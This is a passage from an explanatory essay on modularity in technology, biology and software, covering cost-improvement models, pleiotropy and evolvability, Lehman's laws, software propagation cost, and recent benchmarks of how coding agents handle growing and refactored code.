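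Suppose an engineer adds a power supply on which all twelve parts depend, but which depends on none of them. The only way to redraw its cost is to change it, which also redraws the other twelve costs, so *d*\* rises from 4 to 13. The other parts quickly become cheap, the power supply comes to make up nearly the whole cost, and the modular system ends up improving even more slowly than the fully linked one. A part that many others depend on becomes a bottleneck like this if there is no easier way to improve it. A good interface would remove the bottleneck. If the other parts rely only on a fixed voltage, engineers can replace the power supply without affecting any other cost, and *d*\* goes back to 4.

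The number of bottlenecks also determines how smoothly the cost falls. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. In one, four parts tied as the slowest to improve, so their separate drops in cost averaged out and the total fell steadily. In another, one part was much slower to improve than the rest. The total cost stayed nearly constant for long periods, then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve that part succeeded.

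Real products can improve in jumps too. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) examined 1.7 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain made up an average of 79.3% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. But choosing periods that begin with an advance makes a large first gain more likely, and jumps can have causes other than a bottleneck.

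### Tests on real technologies

A cost curve alone can't confirm the model, because *γ* and *d*\* affect the curve only through their product. The typical 20% fall per doubling requires *γd*\* to be about 3. That could mean each change affects three parts that are fairly easy to improve, or one that is hard to improve.

McNerney and colleagues suggested calculating *d*\* for many technologies and checking whether those with higher values had improved more slowly. This test assumes that differences in *γ* average out, and it needs a substitute for the number of attempts, such as total production or research spending, because the true number is hard to measure. A matrix of whole subsystems will also usually give a different *d*\* from a matrix of individual components.

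In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) ran what they believed was the first test of the link between interactions and improvement. They compared 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They apparently could find a dependency matrix for only one technology with a known rate, so they estimated interactions from patents. First, two researchers read 60 patents for descriptions of parts or functions interfering with one another, such as liquid that might leak from a capacitor and damage nearby components. They chose six words that often signalled such interference: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They rejected "problem" because 42% of its uses had nothing to do with interactions. Then they counted how often the six words appeared in the 100 most-cited patents for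 each technology, relative to the length of the text.

The prediction they tested was about improvement per year, whereas McNerney's model gives improvement per attempt. The two are easy to connect if the number of attempts grows exponentially. Suppose the total doubles every two years and *γ* = 1. If *d* = 1, each doubling halves the cost, so the cost halves every two years. If *d* = 5, halving the cost takes five doublings, or ten years. The yearly rate of improvement is therefore proportional to 1/*d*. Basnet and Magee obtained the same relationship from a fuller model, in which the supply of ideas grows exponentially. So a technology can improve at a steady yearly rate even though each attempt achieves less and less, as long as people keep making more attempts.

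Technologies with fewer of the six words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (*p* = 0.002), which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random groups of 14 technologies and found correlations between 0.41 and 0.81. One or two unusual technologies are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the groups overlapped, so they weren't independent tests.

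It is less clear what the word counts measure. Flywheels had one of the highest counts and CT scanners the lowest, although a flywheel is a much simpler machine. The counts may therefore reflect conflicts between requirements as much as links between parts. Basnet and Magee intended to include such conflicts. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017), the published version of their study, gives the example of enlarging a component to make it stiffer, which also makes it heavier. But McNerney's *d* is the number of affected parts, so the word counts are only an indirect test of his model.

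Other differences between the technologies could explain part of the correlation. Basnet and Magee cite Whitney's argument that chip designers can keep circuits from disturbing one another because the circuits handle so little power. In machines that handle a lot of power, engineers have to match the parts closely to avoid waste, and side effects such as heat are much stronger. But information technologies might also improve faster because they gain more from having smaller parts. Basnet and Magee's fuller model, set out in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), includes a separate factor for such gains from scaling. They estimated that testing it would take reliable figures for at least ten technologies.

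McNerney's exact exponent depends on strong assumptions. Every attempt draws new costs without regard to the present design, and every link, however weak, causes a complete redraw of the linked part's cost. Engineers usually modify an existing design, so they should do better, and McNerney and colleagues accept that this could alter the predictions. Costs must also be able to approach zero, which they can't if a part needs expensive raw materials. In the model, tests always detect harm to the linked parts, so all the delay comes from failed attempts rather than hidden damage. The model also gives links no benefits, so removing one can never hurt.

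The model also keeps the links fixed, although engineers often improve a product by rearranging them. McNerney and colleagues saw that such redesigns could provide another test. If a redesign lowers *d*\*, the product's cost should start to fall faster with each doubling of attempts. Comparing the same technology before and after a redesign would avoid many of the differences that complicate the patent study.

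### The option to keep the old part

In their book *Design Rules* (2000), the Harvard business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark compared redesigning a module to holding a financial option, which gives its holder a right without an obligation. Someone with an option to buy a share for $50 will use it if the share is worth $60 and ignore it if the share is worth $40. Similarly, a team that redesigns a module can adopt the new version if it is better and otherwise keep the old one.

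*Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) gives the example of a computer with four components: a drive system, a main board, a screen and packaging. Redesigning each component is equally likely to add $20 to the computer's value or subtract $20 from it. Suppose the new drive and screen are better, but the new board and packaging are worse. If the components can't be separated, the new computer is worth no more than the old one, but if they can, the designers can keep just the new drive and screen and gain $40. Averaged over all sixteen possible outcomes, the gain is $15 for the inseparable design and $40 for the modular one, assuming designers keep the old version whenever the new one is worse.

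Takizawa (2003), in *Coordination Costs and the Optimal Partition of a Product Design*, sets out the general calculation. Suppose the value of a complete redesign, compared with the present system, follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *S*. If the team adopts the redesign only when its value is positive, the expected gain is *S*/√(2π), or about 0.4*S*. Now divide the same system into *m* equal modules whose values are independent and add up to the value of the whole. Variances of independent quantities add up, so each module has a variance of *S*²/*m* and a standard deviation of *S*/√*m*. The expected gain from all the modules is then

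*m* × (*S*/√*m*)/√(2π) = √*m* × *S*/√(2π).

Splitting the system into *m* modules therefore multiplies the value of one round of redesigns by √*m*, which is 5 for 25 modules. The team can then keep the good redesigns and reject the bad ones, whereas good and bad results largely cancel out when it has to accept or reject everything together.

Baldwin notes that splitting raises the value whatever the shape of the curve, as long as the results are at least partly independent. The factor is exactly √*m* only under stronger assumptions. In the four-part computer, it was 2.7 instead of 2 because the results didn't follow a normal curve. Independence is the most important of these assumptions. If the results of any two modules have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because all the teams rely on the same forecast of what customers want, the factor for 25 modules falls from 5 to about 2.1, and no number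 of modules could raise it above 2.24.

The values of the modules must also be additive. Baldwin contrasts such systems with a production line, whose slowest step limits its output. If 24 of 25 steps become faster, the line produces no more than before unless the remaining step had spare capacity.

The calculation also assumes that a random redesign is as likely to improve the system as to make it worse, however good the system already is. We can include the Optimization Paradox by assuming instead that a complete redesign is on average worse than the present system by *S*. The expected gain from redesigning the whole system at once then falls from 0.40*S* to 0.08*S*. With 25 modules that share the disadvantage equally, the expected gain falls only from 2.0*S* to 1.5*S*, so modularity now multiplies the gain by about 18 instead of 5. Improvement still becomes harder as the system gets better,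 but the ability to reject each module's redesign separately becomes more valuable.

A team can also try several designs for the same module and keep the best. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) describes this value with a function Q(*k*), the expected best result of *k* parallel attempts. If results are normally distributed and the team can keep the old version when no attempt beats it, ten attempts are worth about 3.9 times as much as one. The tenth adds only about a seventh as much as the first, so the best number of attempts depends on what each one costs.

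### What the options cost

Before teams can work separately, somebody has to establish *design rules*, the decisions, including the interfaces, that every module must follow. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) calculate the value of a modular design by adding up the value of the options in each module, less the cost of the experiments, and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. They also distinguish hidden modules, which designers can change without affecting the others, from visible modules, which contain design rules that other modules follow. Replacing a visible module may therefore require changes elsewhere.

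Suppose *S* is $100 million and each module costs $4 million to test and fit into the system. If we ignore the cost of design work, redesigning the system as a single unit is worth about $40 million − $4 million = $36 million. With 25 modules, redesigning is worth about $200 million − $100 million = $100 million. The company should therefore pay up to about $64 million for the design rules if it expects only one round of redesigns, and more if it can reuse them. With 100 modules, testing would cost as much as the redesigns are worth. The best number of modules in this example is 25, but if testing each module cost twice as much, it would be about six.

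Takizawa argues that Baldwin and Clark didn't fully formalise these costs, and adds a cost for each dependency that designers have to coordinate. This cost is higher between teams than within one. Dividing the design more finely is then worthwhile when the results of redesigns are more uncertain or when coordination between teams costs less.

Putting real numbers into the formula is difficult. Investors can use a share's past price movements to estimate how much its price will vary, but a module that nobody has redesigned has no such record. *Valuing Modularity as a Real Option* offers a more flexible method based on computer simulation, but it also needs estimates of the uncertainty. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) applied the option theory to Parnas's keyword-index program and got results consistent with his preference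 for hiding decisions. This result is encouraging, but it covers one small program and doesn't measure how much faster modular programs improve.

The company that pays for the design rules may also collect only part of their value. IBM's System/360 computers had standard connections between their parts, and in the early 1970s other companies began selling storage and memory devices that could be plugged in instead of IBM's own. Baldwin reports that these devices were always cheaper and often faster. Customers benefited from experiments that IBM hadn't carried out, but IBM lost sales. It sued some of its competitors. The courts mostly upheld its intellectual property claims, but the damages were small and many of the competitors stayed in business.

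## Modularity in living things

Selection among random mutations has produced organisms far more intricate than any machine, without engineers to set design rules or decide which part needs work. Minsky compared modules to organs and suggested that modularity makes random change less harmful. If he is right, living things are a good place to look for modularity.

The biological version of a side effect is *pleiotropy*, in which one gene or mutation affects several traits. Cystic fibrosis is mainly a lung disease, but Zhang notes that the mutations that cause it also make men infertile. Sometimes one effect leads to the next. The sickle-cell mutation deforms red blood cells, which then block small blood vessels and deprive organs of blood. Other effects arise separately. Damage to the gene *CryAB* can cause both cataracts and heart disease, because the gene does apparently unrelated jobs in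 the eye and the heart.

*Evolvability* is the ability of random variations to sometimes produce an improvement. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, drew on a finding from computer science, where mutation and selection improved some programs and chip designs but not others. The result depended largely on how the design was written down. If a program stores a machine's setting as an ordinary binary number and each mutation flips one digit, going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) takes four flips at once. In Gray code, an alternative in which neighbouring numbers always differ by one digit, it takes a single flip. The machine is the same in both cases, but a search that changes one digit at a time can get stuck at 7 only when the setting is stored in ordinary binary.

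In organisms, the corresponding code is the *genotype–phenotype map*, which is how differences in genes produce differences in traits. Wagner and Altenberg called this map modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. With such a map, a mutation that improves the jaw rarely harms the leg. They proposed that the map can evolve when mutations alter the effects of other genes or when new genes arise. But they thought biologists knew too little to judge the existing models of how the map became modular.

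### How many traits a gene affects

In Fisher's geometric model, a mutation typically disturbs every trait. To find out how far real genes do this, Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010) compiled experiments in which biologists had disabled or silenced genes one at a time. Zhang's later review gives the median number of traits that each gene affected:

| Organism | Traits | Number of traits measured | Median number affected |
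|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | Cell shape and structure | 279 | 7 |
| Yeast | Growth in different environments | 22 | 2 |
| Yeast | Physiological functions | 120 | 1 |
| Nematode worm | Early development of the embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse | Body structure and physiology | 308 | 6 |

Most genes affected only a few traits, while a few affected many. The effects also fell into clusters. The researchers randomly rewired the links between genes and traits, keeping the number of links for each gene and each trait the same. The real networks were more modular than the rewired ones by dozens of standard deviations.

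Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, objected that these figures were too low. The yeast experiments had left out 1,105 genes, nearly a fifth of the total, whose loss kills the cell. A dead cell differs from a living one in every trait, so including these genes would add a large group with maximum pleiotropy. The experiments could also miss small effects. The researchers recorded only differences between environments, so they counted a mutant that grew slowly in every environment as having no effect.

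Losing a whole gene can do much more damage than a typical mutation. Paaby and Rockman mention *pitx-1*, a gene that sticklebacks can't live without. Some sticklebacks nevertheless evolved a smaller pelvis through mutations that changed only part of what the gene does. Zhang explains that this can happen because a change to the DNA that controls a protein's production may affect only one tissue, while a change to the protein itself affects every tissue that uses it.

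More recent counts vary just as widely. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of human data. In inherited disorders caused by single genes, the median gene was linked to 11 categories of symptoms, and about 6% of genes were linked to only one. In two large studies of common genetic differences, the medians were one and two groups of related traits. A gene's count in the first kind of data did not correlate significantly with its count in the second. *Elucidating the patterns of pleiotropy and its biological relevance in maize* (Khaipho-Burch, Ferebee and colleagues, 2023) estimated that from 1.56% to 32.3% of the stretches of the maize genome it examined were pleiotropic.

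According to *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, the disagreement is about whether small effects matter. All the genes in a cell draw on the same raw materials, so in principle every mutation could affect every trait slightly. Paaby and Rockman remark that this claim can be "both true and inconsequential". In Simon's terms, an organism can be nearly decomposable even if every part has some effect on every other. But many weak effects can add up, so the ones that experiments miss might still matter.

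### Goals that share subproblems

Researchers have mostly used computer simulations to study why evolution would produce modules, because watching modularity evolve in organisms is impractical. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used mutation and selection to evolve simulated electronic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to compute (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. When the goal stayed the same, the evolved circuits were tangled. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*z* XOR *w*), and the circuits became modular, with a separate part for each XOR.

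The two goals share the same subproblems and differ only in how the answers are combined. A circuit that solves each subproblem separately can adapt to the other goal with a small change to its last step, while a non-modular circuit may need many changes. After each switch, the descendants of modular circuits recover first and take over the population.

Changing the goal can also make evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted the generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. In some cases the population reached it much sooner if the goal kept changing, even though it spent part of its time evolving toward other goals. The speedup was largest when the goals shared subproblems, and it grew with the difficulty of the goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution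 of Modular Structure*, later reproduced both the modularity and the speedup in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

However, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and may not appear in other types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way. In the gene networks of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target kept alternating, but modularity didn't increase under any settings, even when only half of the genes counted towards the target.

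Whether modules evolve also depends on how mutations change the strength of links. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) that modules seldom evolve if each mutation adds a random number to a link's strength, but evolve more readily if it multiplies the strength by a random number. Multiplying a weak link's strength usually leaves it weak, while adding to it can easily make the link strong again.

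### A cost on connections

Modules might also evolve because links have drawbacks. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested whether these drawbacks are enough to produce modules when the goal never changes.

The researchers evolved small neural networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Each network had to detect whether both halves contained one of certain patterns, and its score was the share of all 256 possible images it classified correctly. In one treatment, selection depended only on this score. In the other, it also favoured networks with shorter connections a quarter of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

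Clune and colleagues measured modularity with *Q*, the share of a network's links that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance, using the division into modules that makes this difference largest. In the modular version of the twelve-part system, 36 of the 39 links fall inside modules, or 92%, compared with 33% by chance, so *Q* is 0.59. In the fully linked version, no division does better than chance, so *Q* is 0.

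The median *Q* was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. With the cost, 56% of the networks handled the left and right inputs in separate modules, compared with none without it. The median network was also more accurate with the cost (100%, compared with 98% without it), possibly because networks with fewer connections have fewer settings to get right.

To measure evolvability, the researchers took networks that had reached a perfect score and changed the question from "both halves" to "either half". Networks evolved with a penalty on connection length typically needed 3 generations to adapt, and those evolved without it needed 65. For the reverse change, the figures were 12 and about 223. Modularity probably explains much of this difference, since the new question had the same two subproblems as the old one. But the networks evolved with the penalty were also smaller, and selection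 continued to favour short connections after the switch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity.

Selecting for performance alone didn't produce modules, because tangled networks could also score perfectly. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one didn't produce modules either. Penalizing connections increased modularity, though less on a problem that couldn't be split into parts than on one that could. Combining this penalty with changing goals produced the most modular networks.

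Later simulations support parts of this result. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), networks that evolved with a penalty on connections developed modules inside modules, and this hierarchy helped them adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* suggests a more limited role for having few connections. In its simulated gene networks, having few connections strengthened the modularity that other mechanisms produced, and random disturbances to the networks' starting states had a similar effect.

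Networks that evolve to use less wiring don't always become more modular. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes networks evolved to forecast chaotic systems. Selection for accuracy alone greatly reduced their wiring, but their modularity stayed within a narrow range. Accurate forecasting in that task seems to have required a certain degree of modularity, and evolution then found the networks that achieved it with the least wiring.

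### Spare copies and conserved processes

*Gene duplication* can also make random change less harmful. A copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene, so one can keep doing the original job while the other accumulates mutations that might otherwise have been fatal. Most spare copies decay, but occasionally one acquires a useful new function. The copies can also divide the old jobs between them. If an animal had two copies of *CryAB*, for example, one might come to work only in the eye and the other only in the heart. A mutation in either copy would then affect a single organ.

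Duplicated genes don't always become fully separate. A duplication gave humans separate genes for red-sensitive and green-sensitive pigments, but the two genes still share a control region. Zhang notes that a fault in this region can disable both. Genes may also gain new functions faster than duplication can separate them. Martin and Tate (2024), in *Pleiotropy increases with gene age in six model multicellular eukaryotes*, found more pleiotropy in older genes, although these have had the most time to duplicate and divide their functions between copies.

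The American cell biologists John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner proposed another explanation, called *facilitated variation*. Animals share core processes that have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years, such as the ways cells move, signal to one another and build tissues. Gerhart and Kirschner argued that new traits come mostly from changes in when, where and how much an organism uses these processes.

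Suppose a mutation lengthens a leg bone. The longer leg also needs blood vessels, nerves and muscles that fit, and these adjust to the new bone without further mutations. Blood vessels grow towards any tissue that is short of oxygen, and growing nerves send out more branches than they need and keep those that reach a target. The oxygen signal works rather like an interface, because vessel growth depends on the signal and not on what caused the shortage. One random mutation can therefore produce a coordinated change, which is much more likely to be useful than an isolated one.

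The core processes, like the protocol at the Internet's narrow waist, are hard to change because so much depends on them. Barbitoff and colleagues found that selection removes harmful mutations from highly pleiotropic genes, which affect many traits, even more strongly than from genes essential for growth and development. But the pleiotropic genes also showed more signs of recent helpful mutations than expected, so they can still change. *Evolvability in vertebrate segmentation* attributes the variety of finches' beaks and butterflies' eyespots to modular development, but notes that systems can be evolvable without modularity.

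### Can selection favour evolvability?

Processes like vessel growth also help an animal during its own life, for instance when a wound heals, so selection could have preserved them for that reason alone. Selection for evolvability itself would seem to require foresight, since the benefit comes only when conditions change. Draghi and Wagner (2008) replied that selection often appears to anticipate the future because it has accumulated information about the past. Whether selection can favour evolvability then depends on how well past environments predict future ones.

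Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, showed that this can happen in living bacteria. They made lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch repeatedly between two forms, one that makes a mat of cellulose and one that doesn't. Each switch required a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, the researchers replaced it with a successful one. They ran four populations of eight lineages each for up to three years.

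In one population, 59% of the switches eventually came from mutations in a single gene, where a sequence of seven DNA letters had begun to repeat. Repeats make copying errors more likely, and adding or losing a repeat could turn the gene off or on. The mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate across the genome stayed the same. Lineages that switched this way died out in 10% of transitions, compared with 26% before. Two other populations evolved mutation rates about 300 times higher throughout their genomes, which also helped them switch but exposed every gene to damage.

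The experiment succeeded because the same two challenges kept returning and whole lineages competed. Those conditions may be less common in nature. The bacteria also evolved a concentrated source of mutations, not a new division into modules. *The variability of evolvability* found in simulations that how much evolvability evolves varies greatly with the fitness landscape. Complex structure can even appear without selection for it. Chapel and de Boer (2026), in *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination*, simulated gene networks in populations with and without gene shuffling between individuals. Both kinds of population reached the same level of complexity, even without selection.

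*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the explanations for modularity into those in which it has a direct advantage and those in which it is a by-product, for example of gene duplication. Clune and colleagues suggested that both kinds could be right at different times. Selection can't favour modularity for speeding up adaptation until there is enough of it to have an effect. Because connections take energy and materials to build and maintain, selection for fewer of them might produce the first modules. These would speed up adaptation whether or not selection later favoured them for that reason.

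## Modularity and change in real software

Programmers leave a better record of change than evolution does, because they usually save every version of a program and often note why they changed it. In the early 1970s, the computer scientists Manny Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied one such record, that of IBM's main operating system, OS/360, and drew general conclusions from it. Neamtiu (2011) traces what are now called Lehman's laws of software evolution to that study.

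### Lehman's laws

The first law is that people must keep adapting a program they use, or it will serve them less and less well. A tax program, for example, goes out of date when the tax rules change. The second law is that the program's complexity increases as it changes, "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it", in the 1996 wording that *Laws of Software Evolution* quotes. Both laws are about programs used for real-world tasks. A program that solves a fixed mathematical problem doesn't need to change.

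The second law is close to the step Minsky left unstated, that a system's parts interact more as it improves. A programmer on a deadline will often connect a new feature to whatever existing code is nearest. The link works, and nobody has set aside time to remove it later.

The word "unless" makes the second law hard to refute. If a program's complexity stays level, someone can always say that its programmers must have worked to keep it down. Researchers would have to measure that work separately to test the law. The original evidence was also narrow. Derek Jones, who writes a blog about software data, notes that the OS/360 figures were once the only public dataset of their kind, and thinks they would be ignored today. Herraiz (2013) surveyed forty years of research on the laws and found that most of the apparent exceptions came from open-source software.

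### How far a change can reach

Testing the second law also requires a measure of complexity. *Propagation cost* is one that reflects links between parts. It is the share of a system that a change to an average file can reach, directly or indirectly. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (2018) describes the calculation. Researchers mark every direct dependency between files in a matrix, add every indirect one, and divide the number of filled cells by the total number of cells.

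Suppose a shop's program has four files. Report uses Totals, Totals uses Prices, and Invoice uses Prices. In this table, a cross marks a direct dependency and a circle an indirect one. The dashes also count as filled, because a change to a file affects the file itself.

| | Report | Totals | Prices | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | – | × | ○ | |
| Totals | | – | × | |
| Prices | | | – | |
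| Invoice | | | × | – |

Eight of the 16 cells are filled, so the propagation cost is 50%. Suppose a programmer working on Prices needs to format a number and uses existing code in Report. Report, Totals and Prices then depend on one another in a circle, and Invoice depends on all three. The number of direct links has risen only from three to four, but 13 cells are now filled and the propagation cost is 81%.

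Propagation cost does not account for how strong the links are. Both versions of the twelve-part system have a propagation cost of 100%, because the three links between the modules form a ring. Removing one of those links would lower the figure to 67%. Propagation cost is therefore an upper limit on how far harm can spread, and harm may spread much less in a system with good interfaces.

*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2005) used this measure to compare the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. Volunteers in many places had written Linux, while a company had developed the first version of Mozilla. Linux was more modular. Its developers may have needed a modular design because they couldn't easily coordinate in person, but the study compared only two programs, and an operating system does a different job from a browser.

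Mozilla's own history is more informative. Its developers redesigned it to be more modular, and the new design was significantly more modular than the old one and also more modular than Linux. Developers can therefore make a tangled program more modular, as the "unless" in Lehman's second law implies. MacCormack and colleagues called their results exploratory. They compared designs but did not measure how quickly or safely programmers could change Mozilla before and after the redesign.

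### Eight releases of one product

Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, looked for those practical effects at a successful software company. He examined eight releases of its main product, which grew from 9,937 to 13,941 files in the programming language C++. He sorted the files by how many others depended on them and how many they depended on, counting indirect dependencies. Then he compared how often programmers had to fix bugs in each kind of file:

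| Kind of file | Files that depend on it | Files it depends on | Bug fixes, relative to peripheral files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral | few | few | 1 |
| Utility | many | few | 1.5 |
| Control | few | many | 2.4 |
| Core | many | many | 3.4 |

These ratios come from about 94,000 observations, each of one file in one release. They control for the file's size and age, how often programmers changed it for other reasons, and how complicated its code was internally. A core file with complicated code needed about eight times as many fixes as a peripheral file with simple code.

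Control files needed more fixes than utility files. We would expect this if changing a file can cause problems in the files that depend on it, because control files depend on many other files, while utility files mostly have other files depending on them. But utility files may also need fewer fixes because they do simpler jobs.

The core grew from 35% of the files in the first release to 49% in the eighth, and over the same releases the average complexity of the code inside a file fell by about a fifth. The programmers apparently kept individual files simple while the links between files multiplied. The growth of the core fits Lehman's second law well, though someone who measured only the complexity inside files might have concluded that the law had failed here.

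To measure productivity, Sturtevant followed 178 developers and compared each one's output across releases. Comparing different people could be misleading, because a company may assign its best programmers to the core. According to his model, a typical developer would produce 5,359 lines of changes per release when working only on peripheral files and 3,594, or 33% fewer, when working only in the core. In his summary, he gives the loss as 50%, which is closer to the estimates for a developer who only adds features (43%) or only fixes bugs (44%). He also argued that the full loss is larger than the model shows, because people in the core spend more of their time on bugs, which take longer to fix per line.

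All of this evidence is correlational. The code in the core may do harder things, and customers may run it more often and so find more of its bugs. Comparing developers with themselves removes differences in skill but not differences between tasks. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, since a programmer may spend a week on a valuable change of ten lines. Even if links caused the whole loss, complexity can, as Sturtevant points out, bring benefits he didn't measure, such as better performance.

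### Agents that extend their own code

Coding agents are AI models that read files, edit them and run commands with little supervision. They make it possible to repeat an experiment that would be too expensive with people, in which many programmers build the same program and then have to keep building on their own early decisions.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints require the tool to support other programming languages, search by the structure of the code, and offer automatic corrections. If every part of the tool assumes Python files, the agent has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint. The instructions specify only what the program should do, so the agent chooses its own modules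 and interfaces. It starts each checkpoint with its earlier code but no memory of writing it, and it never sees the tests.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a harsh standard, because each checkpoint repeats the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make an agent fail all later checkpoints. But agents also did worse on the tests of the main new features, passing them at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. Orlanski and colleagues cite another test that chained agents' work together, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

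The agents' code also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. (A function is a named piece of code that does one job.) Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. It handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which the agent could have replaced with one shared function.

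To see whether human programmers did better, the researchers took up to 30 saved versions from each of 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 53% of these projects, and its average level was half that of the agents' programs. Erosion rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the rates aren't really comparable. Each agent step adds a whole feature, while the time and work between two sampled versions of a human project vary.

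These results don't establish that erosion made the agents fail, because later checkpoints may simply be harder and no agent took over a well-structured program at a late checkpoint for comparison. The researchers did try telling three models to avoid common kinds of bad code. For GPT 5.5, this cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it fully passed dropped from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The code usually started out cleaner and then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the instructions. Perhaps the extra instructions distracted the agents, or clean code helps only after more rounds than the three to eight in these problems. Either way, this is evidence against a simple link between tidy code and success.

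Agents do some of the upkeep that software needs under Lehman's second law. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 51,412 *refactorings* by agents in open-source Java projects. Refactoring improves the structure of code without changing what it does. Agents explicitly aimed to refactor in 26.1% of their saved changes. The structural gains were statistically significant but small. The most helpful refactorings typically shortened a class (a unit of Java code) by about 15 lines.

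### Agents in good and bad code

A more direct question is whether agents break less when the code they start with is in good condition. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, had AI models refactor short Python programs written for competitions, then ran each program's tests. They rated the original code with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has faults such as deeply nested logic or functions with too many inputs. A score of 9 or more counts as healthy. The table shows how often each model broke a program:

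| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (agent) | 4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 47% |
| GLM-4-32B | 40% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 59% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 63% |

The five mid-sized models refactored all 5,000 programs and clearly did less damage to healthy code than to unhealthy code. For the two Anthropic systems, which refactored 1,000 each, the difference wasn't statistically significant. With a sample of that size, Sonnet's true advantage in healthy code could be anywhere from zero to 7 percentage points. Claude Code was safe partly because it made only minor changes. It mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, and it left the score unchanged in over 60% of the programs that still worked.

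Unhealthy code was easier to break but also easier to improve. Sonnet raised the score without breaking anything in 69% of unhealthy programs but only 50% of healthy ones. This is roughly what the Optimization Paradox predicts.

Two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the score. For any individual program, the score predicted breakages only slightly better than chance. Because each program was a single short file, the study did not test the effect of links between files, which mattered most in the company Sturtevant studied.

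In a follow-up, *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) gave the score to an agent as a tool. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, refactored 24,620 competition programs twice, once using its own judgement and once with reports on the faults in the code. With the reports, it made more structural changes instead of cosmetic ones. The share of attempts that improved the score and still passed all the tests rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, though the agent was aiming at the same score the researchers used to judge it.

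The reports backfired on the worst code. When code scored below about 5 for C++ or 7 for Python, they led the agent to attempt ambitious changes that it couldn't complete safely. It had no access to the tests, so it couldn't find out what it had broken. The reports also led it to introduce new coupling faults, or excessive links between pieces of code. When an agent divides a large function into several small ones, the small functions have to pass information to one another. Each function becomes simpler, but the agent may only have moved the complexity into the links between them, as seems to have happened over the eight releases that Sturtevant studied.

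### If reading code is cheap

These results suggest an objection to the whole case for modular software. Information hiding reduces how much programmers have to keep in mind. An agent that can read a whole program in minutes and run all its tests after every edit may not need that help. If so, designers are putting effort into interfaces for a kind of programmer who is becoming less common.

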